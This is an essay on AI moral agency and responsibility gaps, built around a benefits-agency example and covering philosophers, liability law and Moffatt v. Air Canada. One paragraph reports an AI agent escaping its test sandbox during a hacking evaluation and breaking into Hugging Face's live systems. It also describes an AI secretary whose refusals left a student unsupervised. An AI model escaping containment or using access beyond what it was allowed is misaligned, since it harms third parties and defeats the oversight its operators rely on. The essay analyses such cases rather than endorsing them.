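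Institutional review also happens before the system is in use, and it deals with claimants as a group. It could have established that the form needed a place for medical emergencies, but it could not have anticipated every problem 50,000 people might have. A claimant with an excuse that nobody foresaw still needs someone who can hear it and act on it. She may also want a person to hear her for reasons unrelated to error rates. Green's proposal works best as a condition on the right to human intervention, under which an agency may count its reviewers as a safeguard only after showing that their review is effective.

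## Can an algorithm be a moral agent?

The benefits agency could try using a language-model agent, of the kind companies sell in 2026, to deal with excuses that nobody foresaw. Suppose the agent reads the letter from the hospital, asks when the child was admitted, and writes that a missed appointment is a poor reason to stop a family's income during an emergency. If the claimant disputes a decision, the agent discusses her reasons and sometimes changes the decision. The agency's older algorithm only turns form answers into a score.

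If either system were a moral agent, able to act on moral reasons, it might take over part of the caseworker's responsibility along with the work. (A being can be owed moral concern without being a moral agent, as a newborn baby is.)

Philosophers disagree about what "moral agent" means as well as about whether machines can be moral agents. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, identifies eight meanings of the term, including having moral obligations, acting competently in moral matters and being open to praise and blame. Some writers on machines use "artificial moral agent" for any system that behaves acceptably where morality is at stake. Others loosen the traditional concept so that machines can qualify. The largest group keeps the traditional concept and asks whether a machine could satisfy it.

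### Intentions and feelings

Himma argues in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* that trees grow leaves but do not act, dogs act, and only people deliberate about reasons. The traditional view is that moral agents need something like this ability to deliberate, and that computers lack it.

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, sets out five conditions an action must meet for us to judge it morally. The agent must have mental states, including beliefs, desires and an intention to act. The agent's body must do something, the mental states must cause it, it must have an effect, and the effect must fall on someone it can help or harm. When the benefits algorithm suspends a payment, an internal state of the computer causes an outward event that harms a claimant, so only the condition about mental states is in doubt. Johnson argues that computers have no mental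 states, and that even if we described some of their states that way, they would have no intentions to act, because these come from an agent's freedom. She concludes that computers cannot be moral agents.

She does not treat software as morally neutral, because its designers build their purposes into it and an official who uses it acts partly through those purposes. The designer, the software and the user all need moral scrutiny. On this view, the form's lack of a box for medical emergencies is part of what the agency did to the claimant, even though the form has no intentions.

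The usual objection is that people also make other people, through genes and upbringing. In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) point out that it is hard to write a rule that excludes machines because somebody designed them without also excluding people. Someone who shares Johnson's view could reply that a grown daughter can reject her parents' plans for her, whereas the algorithm cannot decide to stop working for the agency. That seems a better reason to exclude machines than their origin, but it depends on what a system can do, so it leaves open whether some future machine might qualify.

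Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, puts the emphasis on feeling. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Véliz asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent, and argues:

1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Acting for moral reasons requires understanding what it means to hurt or help someone.
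3. Only a being that has felt pain and pleasure can understand this.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. Therefore algorithms are not moral agents.

In her example, a woman asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but if it has never felt pain, it is doubtful that her pain was its reason for moving. A person need not have felt the same kind of pain to sympathize. Someone who has never given birth can sympathize with a woman in labor because they know what pain is like.

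A functionalist, who judges a system by what it does rather than what it feels, will reject the third premise. If a machine responds appropriately to moral reasons and improves when people criticize it, the functionalist sees nothing missing. Véliz replies that a machine would follow imperfect substitutes for moral reasons. A robot told not to make people cry might refuse to vaccinate a child, and programmers could never list all the exceptions. She also argues that calling machines moral agents would let the people behind them escape blame, which would encourage recklessness.

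The reply about substitutes worked better against software that follows a list of instructions. A current language model can explain why a doctor may make a child cry, and nobody had to program that exception. Véliz also wrote that you can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons, but the agency's new agent does change its decisions in response to arguments, whatever explains the change. The danger about blame is real and is a reason to be careful about what we call machines, but it does not show that they lack moral agency.

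Her argument therefore depends on the third premise, and Semler denies that conscious experience is necessary. People are the only uncontroversial moral agents we know, but some features of human moral life may not be essential to moral agency. People born unable to feel physical pain can still understand that hurting others is wrong. They do feel grief and fear, so their example is compatible with Véliz's view, but it suggests that much of moral understanding comes from knowing how pain affects people's lives. It is much harder to say whether all of it could come that way, without any feeling.

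### Moral agency without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, try to avoid questions about minds. Any description of a system includes some features and ignores others, and they call this choice a level of abstraction. At a given level, a system is an agent if it is interactive (it changes state in response to its surroundings), autonomous (it can change state without outside prompting) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it changes state). They call an agent a moral agent if its actions can do good or evil.

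Suppose the benefits algorithm runs every night without an operator and retrains itself each month on the results of appeals. A claimants' adviser who sees only its decisions would notice that it treats missed appointments more leniently in June than in May, so at that level it is adaptable. An engineer reading the code would see a fixed procedure for updating the scores, so at that level its rules never change. The software is therefore an agent in the adviser's description but not in the engineer's. If it never retrained, it would fail the third condition, adaptability, in both.

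Floridi and Sanders separate being a moral agent from being responsible. They call a system "accountable" for any evil it is the source of, which is a much weaker sense than the institutional one. Responsibility also requires the right intentions, which they don't attribute to software. An investigator could thus conclude that the algorithm did something evil, stop looking for a guilty person if there is none, and have the algorithm reprogrammed.

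Véliz objects that this makes the concept of moral agency pointless, because calling someone a moral agent already implies that praise or blame could be appropriate. A tornado also operates without human help, but we learn nothing about morality from that. Semler adds that anyone who revises the concept must explain why it needs revising, and that better technology alone does not bring machines closer to moral agency.

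Floridi and Sanders can answer that their definition covers animals and organizations, whose deeds we often call good or bad without asking about free will. They can add that it lets us treat a retrained algorithm's harmful policy as more than bad luck or a broken part. This is true, but Johnson can do the same by calling the software a moral entity and evaluating it together with its designers and users.

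Another difficulty is that their account calls an agent good if all its actions respect a chosen threshold, and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold is that nobody with a valid excuse loses a payment, one wrongful suspension would make an algorithm or a caseworker evil. The agency could choose a more forgiving threshold, but then the people who choose it are doing the moral thinking.

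In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf argue that a designer remains responsible for a program even if it rewrites itself until nobody can recognize the designer's original intentions. Their reason is that the limits built into the program at the start largely determine how it can change.

Semler separates wrongdoing from responsibility more convincingly. A "deontic" moral agent can act wrongly, while a "responsible" one can also deserve blame. An eight-year-old who torments a classmate arguably does wrong without being fully responsible. This distinction keeps the useful part of Floridi and Sanders' idea but requires much more of an agent than interactivity and adaptability. Semler concludes that existing AI systems are neither kind of agent, because they lack moral understanding and do not respond to moral reasons.

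### The example of companies

People already hold some things responsible that are not human beings. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found the company careless from top to bottom, but no individual ended up with legal responsibility in proportion to the disaster. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that holding the company itself responsible could have filled the gap, and uses companies to argue that some machines could be responsible too:

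1. An agent is fit to be held responsible if it can make moral judgments about its options and act on them, has the information it needs to judge, and controls which option it takes.
2. Some organizations meet these conditions.
3. What an agent is made of does not matter, provided it has these capacities.
4. Nothing in principle prevents engineers from building an AI system that has them.
5. Therefore an AI system could be fit to be held responsible.

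The need for someone to blame is not a reason to consider an algorithm a moral agent. A hurricane can cause enormous damage for which no human is responsible, and that does not make the hurricane responsible.

List argues that "the company decided" is more than shorthand for what its managers decided, because economists and political scientists cannot explain what companies and states do without treating them as agents with goals. He also draws on his formal work with Philip Pettit, which shows that a group can hold a view that none of its members holds. Suppose three officials hear an appeal against a suspension, which is lawful only if the notice arrived, the appointment was compulsory and the claimant had no valid excuse.

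| | Notice arrived | Appointment compulsory | No valid excuse | Suspension lawful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Official B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Official C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority on each condition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the panel votes on each condition and draws its conclusion from those votes, it upholds a suspension that every official thinks is unlawful. If it votes only on the conclusion, it rejects the suspension even though a majority thinks each condition is met. To be consistent, the panel needs a procedure that sometimes departs from the majority's opinion, so its decision is not simply the sum of the officials' opinions.

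There is no such theorem about AI, but List does not think he needs one. A group's decisions consist of what its members do, so he has to show that those decisions are also something more, whereas people only cause an AI system to exist and influence how it works. Parents do the same for a child, and we do not normally hold them responsible for what the child does as an adult. Designers, owners and operators remain responsible for their own parts in what happens, but List holds that these parts need not always add up to full responsibility for the outcome.

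The most serious objection is that a company's moral judgment comes from the people it employs. A company can listen to criticism, give reasons and change course, which Pettit calls being "conversable," but only because its employees understand criticism. When a manager reads a complaint about a child in the hospital and rewrites the policy, it is the manager who understands the complaint. List answers that the company as a whole must respond to reasons, but it does not matter how, and that an AI system would need a different mechanism. This leaves his conclusion possible but weakens the evidence for it. Every organization we know to be conversable contains people, so the example of companies does not show that something without people could be conversable.

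Holding an AI agent responsible may also achieve less than holding a company responsible. A company owns assets and keeps records, and a fine gives its owners and managers a reason to change it. The benefits agency might run 50 copies of its new agent at once, each with the same model and instructions, and close each copy when its case ends. It is unclear whether the responsible party would be the copy, the model or the whole arrangement, and none of them has any money to lose. To address this, List proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if either the system or a legal representative who takes on responsibility for it is fit to be held responsible. Giving the system legal personhood would be a further step.

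### Relationships and appearances

Other philosophers think we shouldn't begin by searching for hidden capacities. According to Semler, Mark Coeckelbergh asks whether an entity appears to us as a morally responsible agent, and David Gunkel considers whether ethics comes before claims about what things are. On this view, we first respond to someone as a member of our moral community and only afterward explain that response by attributing a mind to them.

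The argument starts from the fact that nobody can observe another person's experiences. In practice, we decide whom to hold responsible based on their behavior and our dealings with them. If this is good enough for people, it is unfair to demand proof of an inner life from a machine. We should instead ask what part the machine plays in our relationships and what part we want it to play. Much of this work is about who is owed moral concern, and those who make the argument may not all apply it to agency.

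Semler objects that relationships are too easy to manipulate. A company can give its product a warm voice and a friendly face to get people to use it. Relationships can also rest on a mistake. Someone who gets on well with a voice on the telephone will stop treating it as a person once she learns it is a recording, because she cared about what was on the other end. When people who keep pigs as pets come to think better of them, the relationship reveals abilities the pigs had all along.

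Dominant groups have also excluded others because they did not see them as people they could relate to. A defender of Gunkel could reply that tests of capacity have a bad history too, since men once justified excluding women by claiming that women were less rational. But that claim was false, and women could show that it was. It is harder to know what evidence would help someone who is excluded because of how she appears to others.

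A further problem for the benefits agency is whose relationship with the new agent counts. A claimant who spends an hour discussing her child with it may well feel that someone has treated her kindly or cruelly, while the engineer who adjusts its instructions the next morning sees it as a product with settings.

### Judging the language-model agent

Few of these philosophers were writing about anything like a language-model agent of 2026. Their accounts imply the following about the agency's two systems.

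| Account | Older algorithm | Language-model agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Johnson | No, it has no intentions | No, unless it has intentions that arise from freedom |
| Véliz | No, it feels nothing | No, unless it can feel |
| Floridi and Sanders | Yes at some levels, if it retrains itself | Yes at some levels, if it keeps notes that change how it handles later cases |
| List | No, it makes no moral judgments | Possibly, if it really judges and acts on moral reasons |
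| Coeckelbergh and Gunkel | Probably not, as claimants barely deal with it | Possibly, for people who deal with it as an agent |

The largest disagreement is over what the conversation with the claimant proves. List treats behavior that we can interpret as an agent's as good evidence of agency, but not as agency itself. Véliz thinks the conversation proves little, because a zombie would say the same things. She compares intelligent machines with psychopaths, who can report what other people consider wrong and discuss moral arguments without feeling any conviction. For this reason, some philosophers deny that psychopaths are full moral agents, although criminal courts generally hold them responsible.

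A language model's words are also weaker evidence than a person's. Developers train these models on vast amounts of human writing, including apologies, confessions and arguments about mercy, so a model could learn to produce a convincing apology whether or not it felt or understood anything.

The agency could learn more by changing the cases. If the agent writes that it restored a payment because of the hospital letter, staff can remove the letter and run the case again. If it still restores the payment, the letter was probably not its reason. Staff can also change something morally irrelevant, such as the claimant's choice of words, and see whether the decision changes. Language models sometimes fail this second test, as the experiments on trivial rewording showed. That counts against them, but judges and insurance adjusters are also inconsistent, and people still consider them moral agents.

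Passing such tests would show that the agent's decisions depend on morally relevant facts, which is a large part of what List asks for, but not that the agent cares about those facts or understands why they matter. A checklist with a box for medical emergencies would also restore the payment when someone ticked the box. The comparison with a checklist would become implausible only if the agent also handled unfamiliar excuses well, including ones that conflict with its instructions.

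In a January 2025 thesis, Semler examined language models and systems that learn by trial and error, and concluded that they had only minimal moral competence and no mental states. The thesis considers two theories of mental states. On the first, a system has beliefs and goals if assuming that it does is the best way to predict its behavior. On the second, it needs internal states that represent the world in the right way. Semler finds that existing systems meet neither standard. The finding on the first is more likely to change as systems improve, because the longer an agent pursues a task and works around obstacles, the more useful it becomes to describe it in terms of goals. But having goals falls far short of moral understanding, as the example of the dog shows.

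There is currently no good reason to treat the agency's new agent as responsible for its decisions. It might satisfy a modest definition of agency, and some of its behavior resembles a response to moral reasons. But nobody has shown that it understands those reasons, and it cannot make amends or bear a penalty. The case against holding the older algorithm responsible is much stronger, because it never receives the reason that ought to change its decision.

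### Which roles should machines have?

Behdadi and Munthe propose asking how far machines should take part in practices in which we normally treat the participants as responsible moral agents, rather than whether machines are moral agents. They argue that so many concepts of moral agency are in use that people who seem to disagree are often discussing different things. Agreeing on the right definition would also not tell an organization what to do with its software.

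A caseworker's job includes several such practices, and the answer may differ between them. The agency might let the new agent read letters, ask for missing documents and restore payments, since a mistaken restoration usually costs only money. It could let the agent explain a decision if tests showed that the reasons it gave were the ones that affected it. The agency might reserve the suspension of a family's payment for an official, because the claimant needs someone to hold to account. It should certainly not let the agent accept blame on the agency's behalf.

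The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes looking back to find who was at fault from deciding in advance what someone ought to do. This distinction helps explain how the agency can assign a software agent the task of checking every medical letter, much as it would assign it to a new caseworker, without supposing that the software agent will deserve blame for missing one.

Véliz finds the proposal to drop the question of whether a machine is a moral agent unsatisfying because the question has a practical consequence. If the machine is not a moral agent, somebody else has to take responsibility for what it does. Semler similarly argues that disagreement about the conditions for moral agency is a reason to work on them further. Behdadi and Munthe can reply that their proposal still takes capacities into account, since feeling, independence and moral competence can all count as reasons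 for or against giving a machine a particular role. A thesis by Stenseke likewise proposes a theory that connects the capacity-based and practice-based approaches.

This works well for tasks such as reading letters, where the agency needs to know only how reliably the agent does them. It works less well for blame. Whether someone deserves blame seems to depend on what they are like, and it would be odd to settle that by asking which answer would be useful. Behdadi and Munthe also suggest that, as a precaution when we are unsure, we should treat too many things as moral agents rather than too few. For blame, treating too few things as moral agents does less damage. If the agency wrongly treats its software as a moral agent, its managers gain an excuse. If it wrongly denies that the software is one, it can still correct the software and compensate the claimant.

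They acknowledge that they face what they call the demarcation problem. Any rule that keeps machines out of a role may also exclude some people who belong in it, and loosening the rule to include all those people may let machines in. If the agency required every decision-maker to explain each decision fluently in writing, its language-model agent would pass easily, but an experienced caseworker whose stroke had impaired her speech and writing might fail, even if she still knew exactly when to make an exception.

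## Who is responsible when no person made the decision?

If software cannot deserve blame, then either people are responsible for what it decides or nobody is. Suppose a benefits agency's algorithm stops the income of a woman whose child is in the hospital. Her caseworker, the programmer and the head of the agency could each truthfully say that they never decided her case. Philosophers have argued since 2004 about whether such cases leave a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is responsible. Meanwhile, courts have had to decide who pays compensation.

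### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, described the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argues:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone usually has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so she is responsible when it works as described, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not.
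3. A machine that learns during use changes the rules it acts on, so neither of them can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
4. Therefore it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible for some of the harm it causes.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
6. Therefore society needs a new way of dealing with these harms, in morality and in law.

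In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator that learns a building's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The elevator learns by trial and error, so it has to make some mistakes. Experts also cannot always check each decision. Another of his examples is software used to diagnose lung cancer in rural areas because no senior pathologist is available there.

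The agency's older algorithm follows fixed rules that an engineer can read, so the third premise does not apply to it unless it retrains itself. The agency's language-model agent is a harder case. Developers usually finish training such a model before release, but the argument depends more on unpredictability than on continued learning, and nobody can predict what the model will do with every unfamiliar letter.

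### Weapons and the wish to punish

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies a similar argument to war and reaches a stricter conclusion. Sparrow imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets. If it has also learned to make choices the programmers could not predict, he argues, blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.

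An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that some shells will go astray, and is responsible when they do. Sparrow thinks this responsibility doesn't extend to a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders no longer determine what it attacks. He thinks punishing the machine would be pointless unless it could suffer in a way that the victims' relatives would recognize as suffering. He also holds that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, which is part of the respect we owe even to enemies, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

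Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for a commander to control fully but too immature to carry full responsibility. His argument applies only to machines in that middle position. He accepted that the weapons of 2007 were still comparable to artillery, and that when a device has little autonomy, whoever put it in place is responsible. Today's AI agents act far more independently, but it is unclear whether they have reached the middle position, because a system can run unattended without choosing its own ends.

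*Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) identifies a problem that would remain even if victims were fully compensated. People who suffer harm tend to look for a culprit who deserves punishment. When a robot causes the harm, there may be no such person, but people still want to punish someone and may settle for a scapegoat. At the benefits agency, an obvious candidate is the reviewer who had 58 seconds to approve the suspension.

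### Four gaps

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that the term "responsibility gap" covers at least four problems. The examples in the last column apply the paper's definitions to the benefits agency.

| Gap | What is missing | At the benefits agency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for a wrong | Everyone involved in a wrongful suspension has a good excuse |
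| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own actions to one another | The caseworker cannot tell the claimant why she approved the suspension |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to a public forum | The legislature asks how the rule works, and only the supplier knows |
| Active responsibility | People who recognize a duty to prevent harm and act on it | The engineers measure speed and accuracy but never ask about family emergencies |

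Matthias and Sparrow were mainly concerned with whether anyone deserves blame. The agency could satisfy the legislature by publishing its code and explaining it well, but there might still be nobody to blame. Paying the claimant what she was owed would not teach the engineers to ask about emergencies.

A responsibility gap can also arise with a machine that doesn't learn. When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to say who was responsible for what. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, inadequate testing, a badly designed interface and poor investigation of earlier reports all contributed. The researchers who analyzed the accidents found it hard to blame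 any single person.

### Does deploying the system count as control?

The head of the benefits agency cannot know which claims the algorithm will decide wrongly, but can know that it will make about 12,000 mistakes a year. Someone who throws bricks off a roof doesn't know whom he will hit either, but we still hold him responsible.

Choosing to deploy an unpredictable system can make someone responsible for harms of a foreseeable kind. People often have duties to guard against a kind of harm without knowing when it will happen or to whom. A power company, for example, should fence off its equipment even though it cannot know which child would otherwise climb it. Matthias addresses this point only in footnotes. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning elevator without proper warnings, but calls that a different issue from responsibility for what the elevator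 does. He also dismisses statistical predictions because knowing that 97% of elevators perform well does not guarantee that a particular one will, but someone can have a duty to guard against failures without knowing which elevator will fail.

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which an AI agent escaped its test environment through a previously unknown flaw during an OpenAI test of hacking ability. The agent then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. No person directed each one, but people at OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced exploits, reduced its tendency to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben therefore thinks it is misleading to say the model "went rogue."

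A person can be responsible for deploying a system without deserving blame for the result. The agency's caseworkers used to make 20,000 mistakes a year, so its head could reasonably defend switching to the algorithm even though the switch was certain to harm some people. The claimant might then have nobody to blame, but only because the head had a justification, which she could still ask to hear.

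The hardest cases are those where a careful deployer could not have foreseen even the kind of harm. Suppose the agency's agent misreads hospital letters from one model of scanner, a fault that no reasonable test would have revealed. The error looks like an ordinary accident. Matthias says that if a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost, so he needs a reason to treat learning machines differently. He could point out that such cases are becoming more common, or that the claimant receives what looks like a decision about her, with her name and a reason on it.

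Excusing deployers for whatever they did not foresee would also give agencies a reason to test their software less. Failing to run reasonable tests therefore has to count as a fault in itself.

### Can existing practices absorb the gap?

Some philosophers deny that there is a gap. Danaher (2022) summarizes Daniel Tigard's argument for this view in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If we can trace responsibility to a human for what a machine did, there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not a suitable target for blame, then it was a mistake to demand someone to blame. This is a fair reply to people who insist that every harm must have a culprit. It does not help with the other gaps, since the claimant's demand for an explanation is reasonable whether or not anybody deserves blame.

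Other writers draw on existing practices of delegation. Sven Nyholm, whom Danaher also discusses, compares using a machine to supervising people, because a supervisor can be responsible for what others do without controlling their every movement. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues against Sparrow that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for autonomous weapons.

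IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* describes a proposal by the legal scholar Neha Jain to use two existing doctrines. Under innocent agency, a person who uses someone unwitting to commit a crime, such as a child sent to deliver a bomb, is guilty as if they had committed it themselves. Under command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of crimes by subordinates that the commander should have prevented or punished. Innocent agency normally requires that someone intended the crime, and command responsibility that the commander knew or should have known about it. These doctrines would hold responsible people who use machines maliciously or carelessly, but not the agency whose scanner problem nobody could have expected.

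### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could sign a "blank check," accepting responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Sparrow worried that it would be unfair to blame an officer for a machine no one could control. It is at least less unfair if the officer volunteers. The scheme might also make powerful people more cautious, because a general who will lose her career if the weapon kills civilians has a reason to ask how well it works.

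But a person can agree to take the blame without deserving it. A man who offers to serve his brother's prison sentence does not become guilty of the crime. The blank check works better for duties that people can take on voluntarily, such as explaining, apologizing, resigning and paying.

Trystan Goetze's *Mind the Gap* (2022) makes a related proposal based on vicarious responsibility, or responsibility for what someone or something else does. When a dog bites a visitor, its owner apologizes, even if she trained it well, because of her relationship to the dog. Similarly, a developer who took every reasonable precaution could still owe a response to the people the software harmed. It would seem wrong for either of them to be indifferent, though it is hard to say how much more than an apology they owe.

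### Answerability without fault

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) develops the most detailed version of this idea. In its example, the leader of a research group uses an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour. Checking each message would defeat the purpose of having the secretary, so she sets out in advance its goals, its limits, what it should take into account and when it must ask her. Afterward she reads its records and revises these instructions. Over time, the secretary declines so many meetings that one student is left without supervision, although each refusal might have looked reasonable on its own.

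Baum and colleagues argue that the student can demand an explanation and the leader must give one, even if her instructions were sensible and she could not have foreseen the pattern. They call this duty strict moral answerability, borrowing "strict" from law, where it means responsibility does not depend on fault. The leader may justify what happened, offer an excuse, show the harm was outside her role, or apologize. She is open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened.

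The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. An unforeseeable harm seems to give them none, so it is unclear why the leader should have to answer for one. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's reply that she had an earlier opportunity, when she could have taken precautions against that type of harm. This reply works well when the type of harm is familiar and only the particular case is a surprise, but less well when nobody had thought of the type. Whether she is answerable then depends on how broadly we describe her duty, since a duty to "protect students' interests" covers almost any surprise.

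Their account also allows several parties to be fully answerable for the same harm. If the secretary ignored clear instructions, the developer may also owe the student an explanation, and this would not reduce what the leader owes.

Under this view, the head of the benefits agency could not dismiss the claimant by saying that the computer decided. If the head gave her a serious answer instead, she would be better off and the accountability gaps would largely close. People who want to punish someone would still have no culprit, and Baum and colleagues leave open who should pay compensation. They also acknowledge that an organization could write instructions and keep inspection records merely for show. Their account does not cover cases in which several agents and several principals interact, such as the chain of AI agents that suspended casual workers.

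### Are some gaps welcome?

Danaher thinks we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. A doctor with two dying patients and the resources to save only one faces what he calls a tragic choice, because whichever patient she saves, she fails a duty to the other. People cope with such choices by persuading themselves that the choice wasn't tragic, by handing it to someone else, or by making it and living with the consequences. Handing it to another person only moves the burden. A machine would not suffer from having decided, so delegating to it could spare everyone that burden, as long as we don't insist on holding a person responsible anyway.

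This would benefit doctors, but someone still has to decide how the machine ranks patients. A committee that writes the rule makes the tragic choice once for thousands of people it will never meet, which may be easier to bear. Patients' families may also lose the person who could have explained the decision.

Danaher claims only that some responsibility gaps are welcome, and he accepts that some designs for autonomous machines make tragic choices more burdensome. His argument does little to help the benefits agency, because ignoring a hospital letter is not a tragic choice. An agency short of money might also be tempted to describe ordinary budget decisions as tragic choices.

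### The Accountability Horizon

Baum and colleagues' remark about the pie bears directly on a theorem from April 2026. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that once AI systems are autonomous enough, no legitimate way of dividing responsibility among individuals exists. They require any division to follow four rules:

- Nobody receives a share unless their action affected the outcome.
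- Nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
- At least one share is more than trivial.
- The shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to loops in which people and AI systems respond to each other. For example, a doctor acts on a recommendation from software and reports back, and the software adjusts its next one. The model assumes that each AI system acts partly on human wishes and partly on a policy of its own, and that the loop settles into a stable pattern.

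A system's autonomy here is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how often it acts outside what people would approve, and the other measures how independent its beliefs are of its supervisor's. Λ is the lowest autonomy of any AI system in the loop. According to the proof, no member of the loop can foresee the loop's outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. Each member's share of responsibility has the same limit, so the shares of n members can total at most n(1 − Λ). The proof covers outcomes that nobody outside the loop affects, so no one else can take the remainder. The shares can therefore add up to 1 only if Λ is at most 1 − 1/n, the limit that Tibebu and Shemtaga call the Accountability Horizon.

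For a loop of three, the limit is about 0.667. If Λ is 0.7, each member can take at most 0.3 of the responsibility, so the three together can take at most 0.9 and the remaining 0.1 belongs to nobody.

None of the paper's three worked examples exceeds its limit. A hospital system scores 0.175 and a group of trading agents scores 0.621, where the limit for both is 0.667, and a government office has no loop. Only a modified version of the trading example, with its autonomy raised to 0.7, exceeds the limit. The paper also reports simulations of 3,000 invented systems, but these only check that the model is internally consistent.

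The assumptions are not very plausible. Suppose a man loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and fires. If the stranger dies, the man is fully responsible. But under the second rule, his share of responsibility cannot exceed one-sixth, the probability of the death. If nobody else affected the outcome, the shares cannot add up to 1. The contradiction comes from confusing how likely an outcome was with how responsible someone is for it. It arises here without any AI or loop, so it does not depend on autonomy.

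The limit on foresight is also doubtful. If an outcome happens 95% of the time, people can foresee it with considerable confidence even if they know nothing about the AI systems. And the theorem considers only outcomes that nobody outside the loop affects, so it leaves out the person who decided to set up the loop, who is often the first person we would want to question.

Even below the limit, AI systems can receive shares of responsibility, so the result is less reassuring than it sounds. In a loop of one doctor and two programs with equal foresight, dividing responsibility in proportion to foresight would give the programs two-thirds of it. The theorem does reflect a real difficulty, since feedback between people and machines can make outcomes hard to predict, but its main lesson may be that responsibility should not be divided this way. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves suggest assigning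 it to groups, and point out that courts can already hold several defendants jointly liable for a harm nobody can divide.

### Who pays?

Nearly twenty years after his original paper, Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, as well as rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule." Liability law is one way to do this.

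In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. A victim would still have had to prove that the defendant had broken a duty of care and that the AI system's output had caused the harm. The court could have presumed that the fault had influenced the output if this was reasonably likely. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year. Claims based on fault still depend on national law, and a victim may have to prove how an opaque system went wrong.

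The EU did adopt a revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage from defects even if they were not at fault. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a victim to prove that the product was defective, that the defect caused the damage, or both, a court can presume what she has shown to be likely. The directive's preamble almost directly answers Matthias's argument by stating that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm it causes. Manufacturers can still defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries may restrict this defense.

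The directive would do little for the claimant with a child in the hospital, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not a missing benefit payment on its own. Her best route is still to appeal the agency's decision and recover the money she is owed.

A court may not need to know much about software to decide who is responsible for its output, as a Canadian case from February 2024 shows. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterward. Another page on the airline's website said he could not. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a British Columbia tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible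 for everything on its website, including what the chatbot said. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it had to pay Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, but its reasoning is convincing because Moffatt was dealing with Air Canada, which had chosen to communicate with him through software.

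DeBardeleben points out a limit of this approach. A human employee knows that taking a dangerous shortcut may cost her the job, but an AI agent has no career or reputation to protect. The threat of liability affects the agent only if the company responds by changing the software or restricting what the agent can do. If the company merely sets money aside for claims, the agent will take the same shortcut again.

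### Could the software be a legal person?

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider, among other options, a special legal status for robots in the long run. Under that status, the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for repairing any damage they caused. Many experts in AI and law objected, and in 2020 Parliament said that AI systems should not have legal personality.

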